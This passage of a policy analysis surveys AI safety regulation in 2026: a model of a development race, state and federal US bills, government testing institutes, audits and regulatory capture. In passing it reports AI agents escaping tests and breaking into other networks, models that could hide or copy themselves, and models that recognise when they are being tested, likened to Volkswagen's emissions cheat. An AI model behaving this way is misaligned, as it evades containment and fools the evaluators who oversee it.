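| All three race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| A common rule delays everyone by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

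The accord leaves every term in the formula unchanged, so in this model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still lead developers to do more safety research. The third row shows that the extra research would reduce the risk, although developers would respond by racing harder, another case of risk compensation. Turning the accord into law would make the audits binding but would not limit speed.

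The 75% in the first row is an assumption. Gan takes it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that racing developers choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. When he starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. The conclusion about the accord also follows almost directly from the setup, because audits can't affect speed in the model. In practice, an auditor's report might persuade a board to delay a release. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and any accident short of a catastrophe, such as the escapes that led OpenAI to pause.

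### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of these promises into legal duties.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Checks and penalties | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents and risks from internal use | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
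| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same group | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | Publish safety information, keep a safety framework and report incidents | Independent auditors check developers every year | Audits begin in 2028 |

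The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A company that publishes a framework under SB 53 must follow it. But the company writes the framework and, as Anthropic did with its own policy, can later weaken it if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

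California's law covers some risks before a model reaches the public. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees who work on these risks can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

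The incident-reporting rules are narrower. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's network, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

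The penalties are small for the largest developers. A company with annual sales of $40 billion takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A bill from New York legislators, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would instead set daily fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. A repeat violation that lasted thirty days could cost $90 million. The bill would also require yearly outside audits and cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

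Two California bills concern the people who would check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would reward developers for submitting to checks, but it could also protect a developer whose certifier had been too lenient. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

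Enforcement of these laws is at an early stage, and New York cannot punish violations of its law's main requirements until 2027. Federal officials can also act under older laws. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

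Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the most detailed federal bill. Obernolte introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
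| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Follow a published safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. The verifiers would assess whether a developer had done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can yet measure the benefits or the risk reliably, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model, as steamboat inspectors could under the 1838 law. The developer would also choose its own verifier. Congress's audit office would have to report every year on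 whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

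A verifier that found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington.

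Unlike approval before sale, this power would cover the period before release. An order could stop a company from using a dangerous model internally or from continuing to train it. But the burden of proof would be on the government, as it is under the EU's AI Act.

### Other federal bills

| Bill | When it would apply | What it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill | Before release | Ban the release of a model whose developer does not take part in federal testing |
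| Secure A.I. Development Act | At least 21 days before release | Make the developer give the National Security Agency the model's weights |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After certain catastrophic incidents | Let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | As soon as it became law | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a safety agency exists |

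Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill in 2025 and asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The Department of Energy would run the tests. The ban would also apply to models that developers release for anyone to download. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, this is enough to hurt even the largest companies. I doubt it, because a developer with annual sales of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, and the minimum fine would be less than 1% of that.

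Penalties under Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would start much lower, at $100,000 for each day the model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The Act would also create an AI Risk Board. The U.S. Senate (2026) published text for such a board that defines frontier models by the dangerous tasks they can do or could be modified to do. This definition would cover a dangerous model that needed little computing power to train, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had tested the model. A separate proposal by Warner and Senator Brian Schatz would set up an AI Safety Board with daily penalties.

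The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, which is about 9% of daily sales in the same example. According to PolicyRisk, a wilful violation could also bring up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison may deter executives more than a fine that shareholders pay.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, as saying that the law is necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm". A company can cut off customers who use a model on the company's servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded or stolen. For a model that can hide or copy itself, the switch will work only if researchers can find a reliable way to contain the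 model. The bill also makes an incident the trigger for a shutdown order, so the order would come after the harm had begun.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would halt advanced AI development, which could resume only after the government had created an agency. This would give AI companies a strong reason to help create one, but a president could prolong the halt by not setting the agency up. The bill's definition of superintelligence could also cause problems. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research and the ability to enter secured systems without permission. AI agents entered such systems without permission in the summer of 2026, so a court might have to decide whether some existing models already qualify.

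Senate negotiators have discussed a less specific duty, which would require developers to take reasonable care to prevent harm and let the Commerce Secretary demand proof or send government auditors to test a product, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). What counts as reasonable care can change as research improves, so Congress would not have to amend the law for each new test. But companies would have to guess what the duty required until regulators or courts decided some cases.

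### The new Congress and the states

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the new majority will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

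Some Republicans support new rules. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that members had not agreed on the core of a bill, or on whether it should override state law.

That dispute has already stopped several proposals. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. In March 2026, a group of Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s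 AI Moratorium* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in June. Their draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but not how people use it. In return, large developers would have faced audits every six months, and CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have received $300 million (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Two software and technology trade groups backed the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised its limits on the states. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for talks (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

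The FRONTIER Act replaced the three-year freeze with a narrower but permanent limit. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports, but they could still regulate the use of AI and protect children. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the limit targets. After the elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

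The White House argues that conflicting state laws would slow American companies down. This is a fair concern for rules about how developers build models, because a developer can hardly train a different version for each state. The concern is weaker for incident reports, which a company can send to several states with little extra work. Strict local rules also do not necessarily drive an industry away, as the Cambridge ordinance on gene splicing showed.

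If Congress overrode state laws and the federal agency then did little, no state could regulate in its place. A federal minimum standard that let states go further would avoid this problem. Companies dislike that arrangement because the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country.

### Who decides that a risk is imminent?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that a president could use a shutdown power to target AI companies he dislikes or to censor models whose answers displease him. It cites the White House's recent treatment of Anthropic and how officials have applied their own framework for evaluating models. That framework is probably the voluntary pre-release review of certain models that Trump ordered in June 2026 (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*).

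Cato does not oppose every such power. It wants Congress to name the responsible agency, set a clear threshold, and require the government to prove its case before a judge. It cites Anthropic's draft bill as an attempt at a clear threshold. The draft sets it at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is similar to the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

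The FRONTIER Act meets most of these conditions. It puts the burden on the Commerce Secretary and bars other federal officials from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The main difference is that the Act would let the Secretary issue an order before any judge had seen the evidence, while Cato wants a judge involved first, with a fast procedure for emergencies. Under the Act, a developer might lose 45 days of sales to an order that a court later rejected. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary issue an immediate order that would expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. Senate negotiators have also discussed letting companies go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

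A narrow threshold such as 50 deaths is less helpful when an official acts before a disaster, because the official has to predict the deaths rather than count them. Unless researchers can show how likely a model is to cause that much harm, the Secretary will rely on judgement, and a court will have difficulty telling an honest mistake from a pretext. Better evaluations would therefore protect companies from arbitrary orders as well as the public from harm.

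Officials can also misuse discretion by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act would permit but not require the Commerce Secretary to stop a dangerous model, and Trump has called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. An independent board might be less exposed to pressure from the president, although Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Courts could deter some dangerous behaviour without a shutdown power. Cato suggests clarifying who is liable for AI agents, because an employer is normally liable for harm that an employee causes at work, but not for the same harm caused by an agent. Bills from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and from Trahan, would let victims of hacking sue the companies behind the agents. This would make developers bear more of the cost of an accident, but compensation comes only after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

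### Smaller companies and China

Critics also worry that safety rules will burden small companies and protect large ones from competition. The bills try to avoid this with thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a start-up that trained one very large model would have to publish a report and disclose serious incidents, but it would not need a yearly audit. Audits would be required in the next tier, for developers that have spent at least $1 billion over three years. Brundage and colleagues give $600,000 as the upper estimate for a basic audit. At that price, three yearly audits would cost less than 0.2% of the developer's spending.

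However, the revenue thresholds exempt too much. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on AI but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, no matter how dangerous its models were. The new Commerce official could raise the thresholds by regulation, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress might have to close this gap. RAISE Act 2.0 would avoid this problem by counting only spending.

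A small company could also suffer from rules that apply only to its supplier. If the Commerce Secretary suspended a model for 90 days, every business that had built a product on it would need a replacement. A narrower order could reduce this harm, for example by blocking only the model's most dangerous uses.

The other common objection is that regulation would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation", and Trump wrote in September that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Senate Majority Leader John Thune thinks Congress can guard against the gravest dangers without the United States losing its lead. Whether regulation would help China depends on the rule. A company can publish a framework or report an incident without delaying its next model, and an audit can run alongside development. But a long pause would bind American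 developers while Chinese ones carried on. In Gan's model, one developer that almost stops achieves only 27% of the risk reduction it would if all three did the same. His figures describe companies rather than countries, but a country that paused alone would face a similar problem.

The American lead also depends on computer chips. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, according to licensing records released in November, though none had shipped by then. Members of both parties want to use the year-end defence bill to restrict such sales. If the restrictions kept Chinese developers further behind, American companies could spend a few more weeks testing each model without losing their lead.

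## Scientists and advocates in AI oversight

A regulator that wants to check an AI company's claims needs people who can test a model and notice what is missing from the company's evidence. Most people with those skills work for AI companies or universities. Since 2023, some have moved into government laboratories, advisory panels and campaign groups, and a few have helped to write laws, but almost none of them can order a company to do anything.

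### Britain's government testers

In 2023 the British government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2025. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, officials wanted to run their own tests because developers' safety research followed no common standard and some tests need national security secrets that only governments hold. Officials also doubted that they could write good rules for a technology they didn't understand.

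The AI Security Institute recruited many of its leaders from the companies whose models it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, was its chief technology officer until September 2026, when she became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

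The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release and publishes some of the results, along with its testing software. In one study, it compared the hacking skills of models that anyone can download with those of models that companies keep on their own servers. The best downloadable models matched company models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Regulators can use this gap to estimate how soon a dangerous ability found only in a company's own model will be available to everyone.

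AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. Its access depends on agreements with companies, yet Anthropic gave it the access to Mythos that EU officials had been unable to get. Companies may be more open with skilled researchers who can't fine them. But they can also withdraw that access, and AISI can't require them to show what they leave out.

On 30 November 2026 AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, a warning from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

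Burnham made AI safety a priority for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will also propose international standards. None of this obliges a company to do anything. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, Anthropic's head said on the same day that the company would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer, but that was Anthropic's own decision.

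### The American centre

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, does work similar to AISI's. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

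The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters of the move think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

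Critics fear that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so, but outsiders could not tell as long as the centre publishes nothing. The Atomic Energy Commission's researchers were in a similar position when managers who wanted more reactors controlled the researchers' reports.

### Advisers, auditors and people who draft laws

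The EU's Scientific Panel gives outside experts a formal role in enforcement. According to Uuk, its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies extreme risks from technology, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, an economist who has led the think tank The Future Society. The Panel can warn the AI Office about risks and ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the Commission decides whether to act. Because the AI Act requires the Panel to give reasons for each warning, officials who ignored a good one would have to explain why if it later proved right.

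The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants the law to require outside audits of every frontier developer. Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, founded it after he left OpenAI. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. AVERI can't make a company accept an auditor, but it can work out what a good audit should contain so that legislators have something to adopt, as American states adopted the mechanical engineers' boiler code.

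Researchers have also helped write bills. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means helping a legislator draft and promote it. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, co-sponsored SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill.

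Their 2025 report favoured transparency, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Thomas Woodside, who had written papers on AI risk with the director of the Center for AI Safety, co-founded the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. The researchers who worked with Wiener got a law on the second attempt, after he had accepted much of what the academics recommended.

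Some campaigners write entire bills themselves. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the British Parliament, would ban the development of superintelligence. Legislators can see from a finished draft how a ban could work, and opponents can attack specific clauses, but a member of Parliament still has to take it up.

### Speaking from inside a company

Employees can see problems that no outside tester would find, but speaking about them can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. The company dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

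The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many dangerous AI practices were legal.

New safety laws partly fix this. Once a law requires a company to follow its own published safety framework, an employee who sees managers ignore the framework can report a violation. California's SB 53 also protects some reports of serious dangers even when no rule has been broken. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would provide similar protection nationwide. A regulator that can't yet test many models itself has a strong interest in such laws, since one employee with the right documents may save it months of work.

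### Campaigning in late 2026

In the first week of December 2026, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least $1 million. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The group's director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Other groups want less. In September, for example, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for binding standards and audits.

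Advocates of stricter AI rules have public opinion on their side, at least in general terms. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But they may not support a particular bill, or care about it enough to change their vote. The industry can also spend much more than the advocates. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives.

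Campaigners can make legislators pay attention, as Ralph Nader did with car safety. They are less suited to settling the details, and a demand to halt all AI development does little to help an agency decide which tests a company should run. Such a demand may still help moderate groups by making an annual audit look like a compromise.

### Lessons from other industries

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, offered people at least $75 an hour, normally for up to 50 hours, to study how safety and welfare standards had worked in other industries. He wanted studies of failures as well as successes, and was especially interested in fields such as finance, where auditors have to judge complicated risks rather than work through a checklist. The project produced several dozen case studies.

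Karnofsky first tried the method on farm animal welfare. Lewis Bollard, a specialist in the subject, told him that activist pressure had done much to make companies accept higher standards, even when the activists had no part in writing them. Karnofsky also concluded that the first version of a standard can matter a great deal, because people who revise it usually want to keep the companies that have already joined and so hesitate to make it stricter.

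If AI standards follow the same pattern, current laws that let developers set their own risk limits may be hard to tighten later. But a producer can drop a voluntary animal welfare label, whereas an AI developer can escape the EU's rules only by leaving the EU market.

### What inspectors cannot yet measure

Even a well-staffed agency would lack some of the tools that AI laws depend on. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the technical research available at the time, and found that many of the documents relied on methods that were undeveloped or did not exist.

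| What a regulator wants to know | What makes it difficult |
| --- | --- |
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Researchers have no tests for many risks, and often disagree about what the existing tests measure |
| Is anyone training a model above the legal threshold? | Outsiders can't easily tell what a data centre's chips are doing |
| Is the company's account of its model true? | An auditor needs deep access, and the company fears that its secrets will leak |

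Testing has improved since 2024, but it is expensive. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, often spends months of staff time on one set of tests. It has to pay skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison, run the model many times, and read the records to find out why the model failed. AISI warned in July 2026 that tests with a small computing budget can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A poorly funded agency could therefore clear a model that a better-funded one would have found dangerous.

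Developers may also tune their models to do well on published tests. Keeping the questions secret might help. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using a computer simulation of AI companies, their customers and a regulator. Secret tests usually brought scores closer to what customers experienced, but on a few tests the gap widened. They present this as a hypothesis to check, since their simulated companies are much simpler than real ones.

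To monitor computing power, an inspector can count a data centre's chips and calculate the shortest time a training run of a given size could take. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, roughly what a leading chip of 2023 achieves in practice. A data centre with 10,000 of them performs 4 × 10^18 a second, so it needs about 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations. With 1,000 chips, it would need most of a year.

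The count doesn't show whether the chips spent those 29 days training a model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also split the training between several sites. Reuel and colleagues therefore list as an open problem how to tell training from ordinary use without seeing a company's data. Another proposal is to build chips that record or limit their own calculations.

To check a company's other claims, an auditor needs to be able to examine a model without being able to steal it. One approach is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the auditor can test the model but not copy it. The auditor also has to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. The company could supply a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights that changes if the weights do, and the auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of the model on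 the company's servers. A match would prove that the weights were the same, but not that the model behaved the same way, because a company can also change a model's behaviour by giving it new instructions or tools.

### Too few people, and lower pay

Agencies also need people who can use these tools. Reuel and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of new American PhDs in AI took government jobs, while more than 65% went to companies and over 25% stayed in universities. These figures come from a 2017 survey. Government recruitment has grown since then, and so has demand for AI researchers elsewhere.

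AI companies pay researchers much more than governments do. In 2025 the standard US federal pay scale ended at $195,200 a year, while AI companies advertised research jobs at well over $300,000, not counting shares. AISI can pay more than most of the British civil service, but its advertised salaries for technical staff reached only about £145,000. University researchers who help a government part-time may also take longer to get a permanent post, because committees reward published research.

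Pay may also make it hard for the EU's AI Office to fill its planned new posts. Fellowships bring some people into government. TechCongress has paid more than 100 technical specialists to work in congressional offices since 2016. That is useful for a legislature with 535 members, but most fellows stay only about a year, and then the office has to start again with someone new.

Agencies can also pay outside auditors to do the work, but Reuel and colleagues warn that auditors are scarce too. They add that technical standards committees rely mainly on experts from the industry, which has an interest in standards that are easy to meet.

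### Building tools or moving into policy

Some argue that skilled researchers can help most by building measurement tools. In their view, safety work inside a company is subject to its managers' commercial priorities, and a scientist who goes into politics gives up a rare skill to compete with experienced lobbyists. A good measurement can change what governments are able to demand. For instance, American regulators could set fuel economy standards because they could test cars on rollers that imitate the road and get consistent readings.

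The Volkswagen scandal partly supports this argument. For years the company sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and found that one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

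Volkswagen offered excuses for more than a year. It confessed after California's regulator had its own engineers repeat the tests and joined the federal environmental agency in threatening to withhold approval of the next year's diesel models. American emissions rules, unlike car safety standards, require approval before sale. The university's instruments exposed the problem, but the admission came only when a regulator with technical staff used its power to refuse approval as a threat. The case is also a warning for AI, because some models can recognise when someone is testing them, as Volkswagen's cars did.

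Few AI graduates go into government, so the claim that policy work is already crowded seems doubtful for technical people. Reuel and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which the regulator's own engineers understood too little. A better test would not have helped if nobody at the agency knew it was needed.

Whether a researcher can contribute more by joining an oversight body or by publishing measurements probably depends on the country. The EU has legal powers but too few experts, so a researcher who joins the AI Office can help it use those powers. In the United States, where the federal testing centre can't compel companies and no longer publishes, public measurements may do more, because states, journalists and courts can all use them. Many researchers can do some of both, for example by serving on a standards committee or taking a year's leave from a university.

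### Knowledge or capture

AISI could hardly have built its tests without people who had worked on frontier models. These people may have friends at the companies, or hope to return. AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to criticise. Its letter to Burnham was unflattering to the industry, and no published evidence shows that these ties have softened its results, though outsiders see only what it chooses to publish.

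Studies of older agencies have found mixed evidence on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 enforcement lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who later joined law firms that defended accused companies had generally been tougher than their colleagues, perhaps because a strong record impressed employers. The study also found signs of leniency among some groups.

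An AI laboratory might want to hire the tester who found the worst flaw in its model, or it might prefer one who had been easy to work with. The patent study suggests that the job an official hopes to get next deserves at least as much attention as the last one. Agencies could apply the rules on shareholdings and waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, and temporarily keep new staff away from a former employer's models. Long waiting periods would discourage some applicants, though.

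Donors can also influence AI oversight. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon fellowship. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from present harms and toward distant catastrophes, and that licensing rules would help the largest companies. Horizon replied that it did not tell its fellows what to advise. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the industry through Karnofsky, one of its leaders at the time, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. None of this shows that the advice was bad, but legislators should know who pays the people who help them.

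### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers, told AP that building superintelligence was like "playing Russian roulette". Some scientists avoid such statements because they fear the public will stop trusting their research.

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy damages a scientist's credibility in an experiment with 1,235 Americans. Each read a post by a fictional climate scientist, who either reported a finding or urged people to support a policy. Readers trusted the scientist about equally in every version except one, in which his call to build more nuclear power plants lowered his credibility. The experiment measured the effect of a single post about climate change, so it can't rule out damage from years of campaigning.

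Taking sides in an election seems riskier. In a 2023 study, Floyd Zhang told some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who were told this trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its advice on COVID-19, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. In late 2026, members of both American parties were proposing AI safety bills, so a scientist could still back a bill without siding with a party.

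A financial interest may damage an advocate's credibility more than an opinion does. Opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and might profit from the bill. He gave up his stake in July 2024, after they had been using it against him for weeks.
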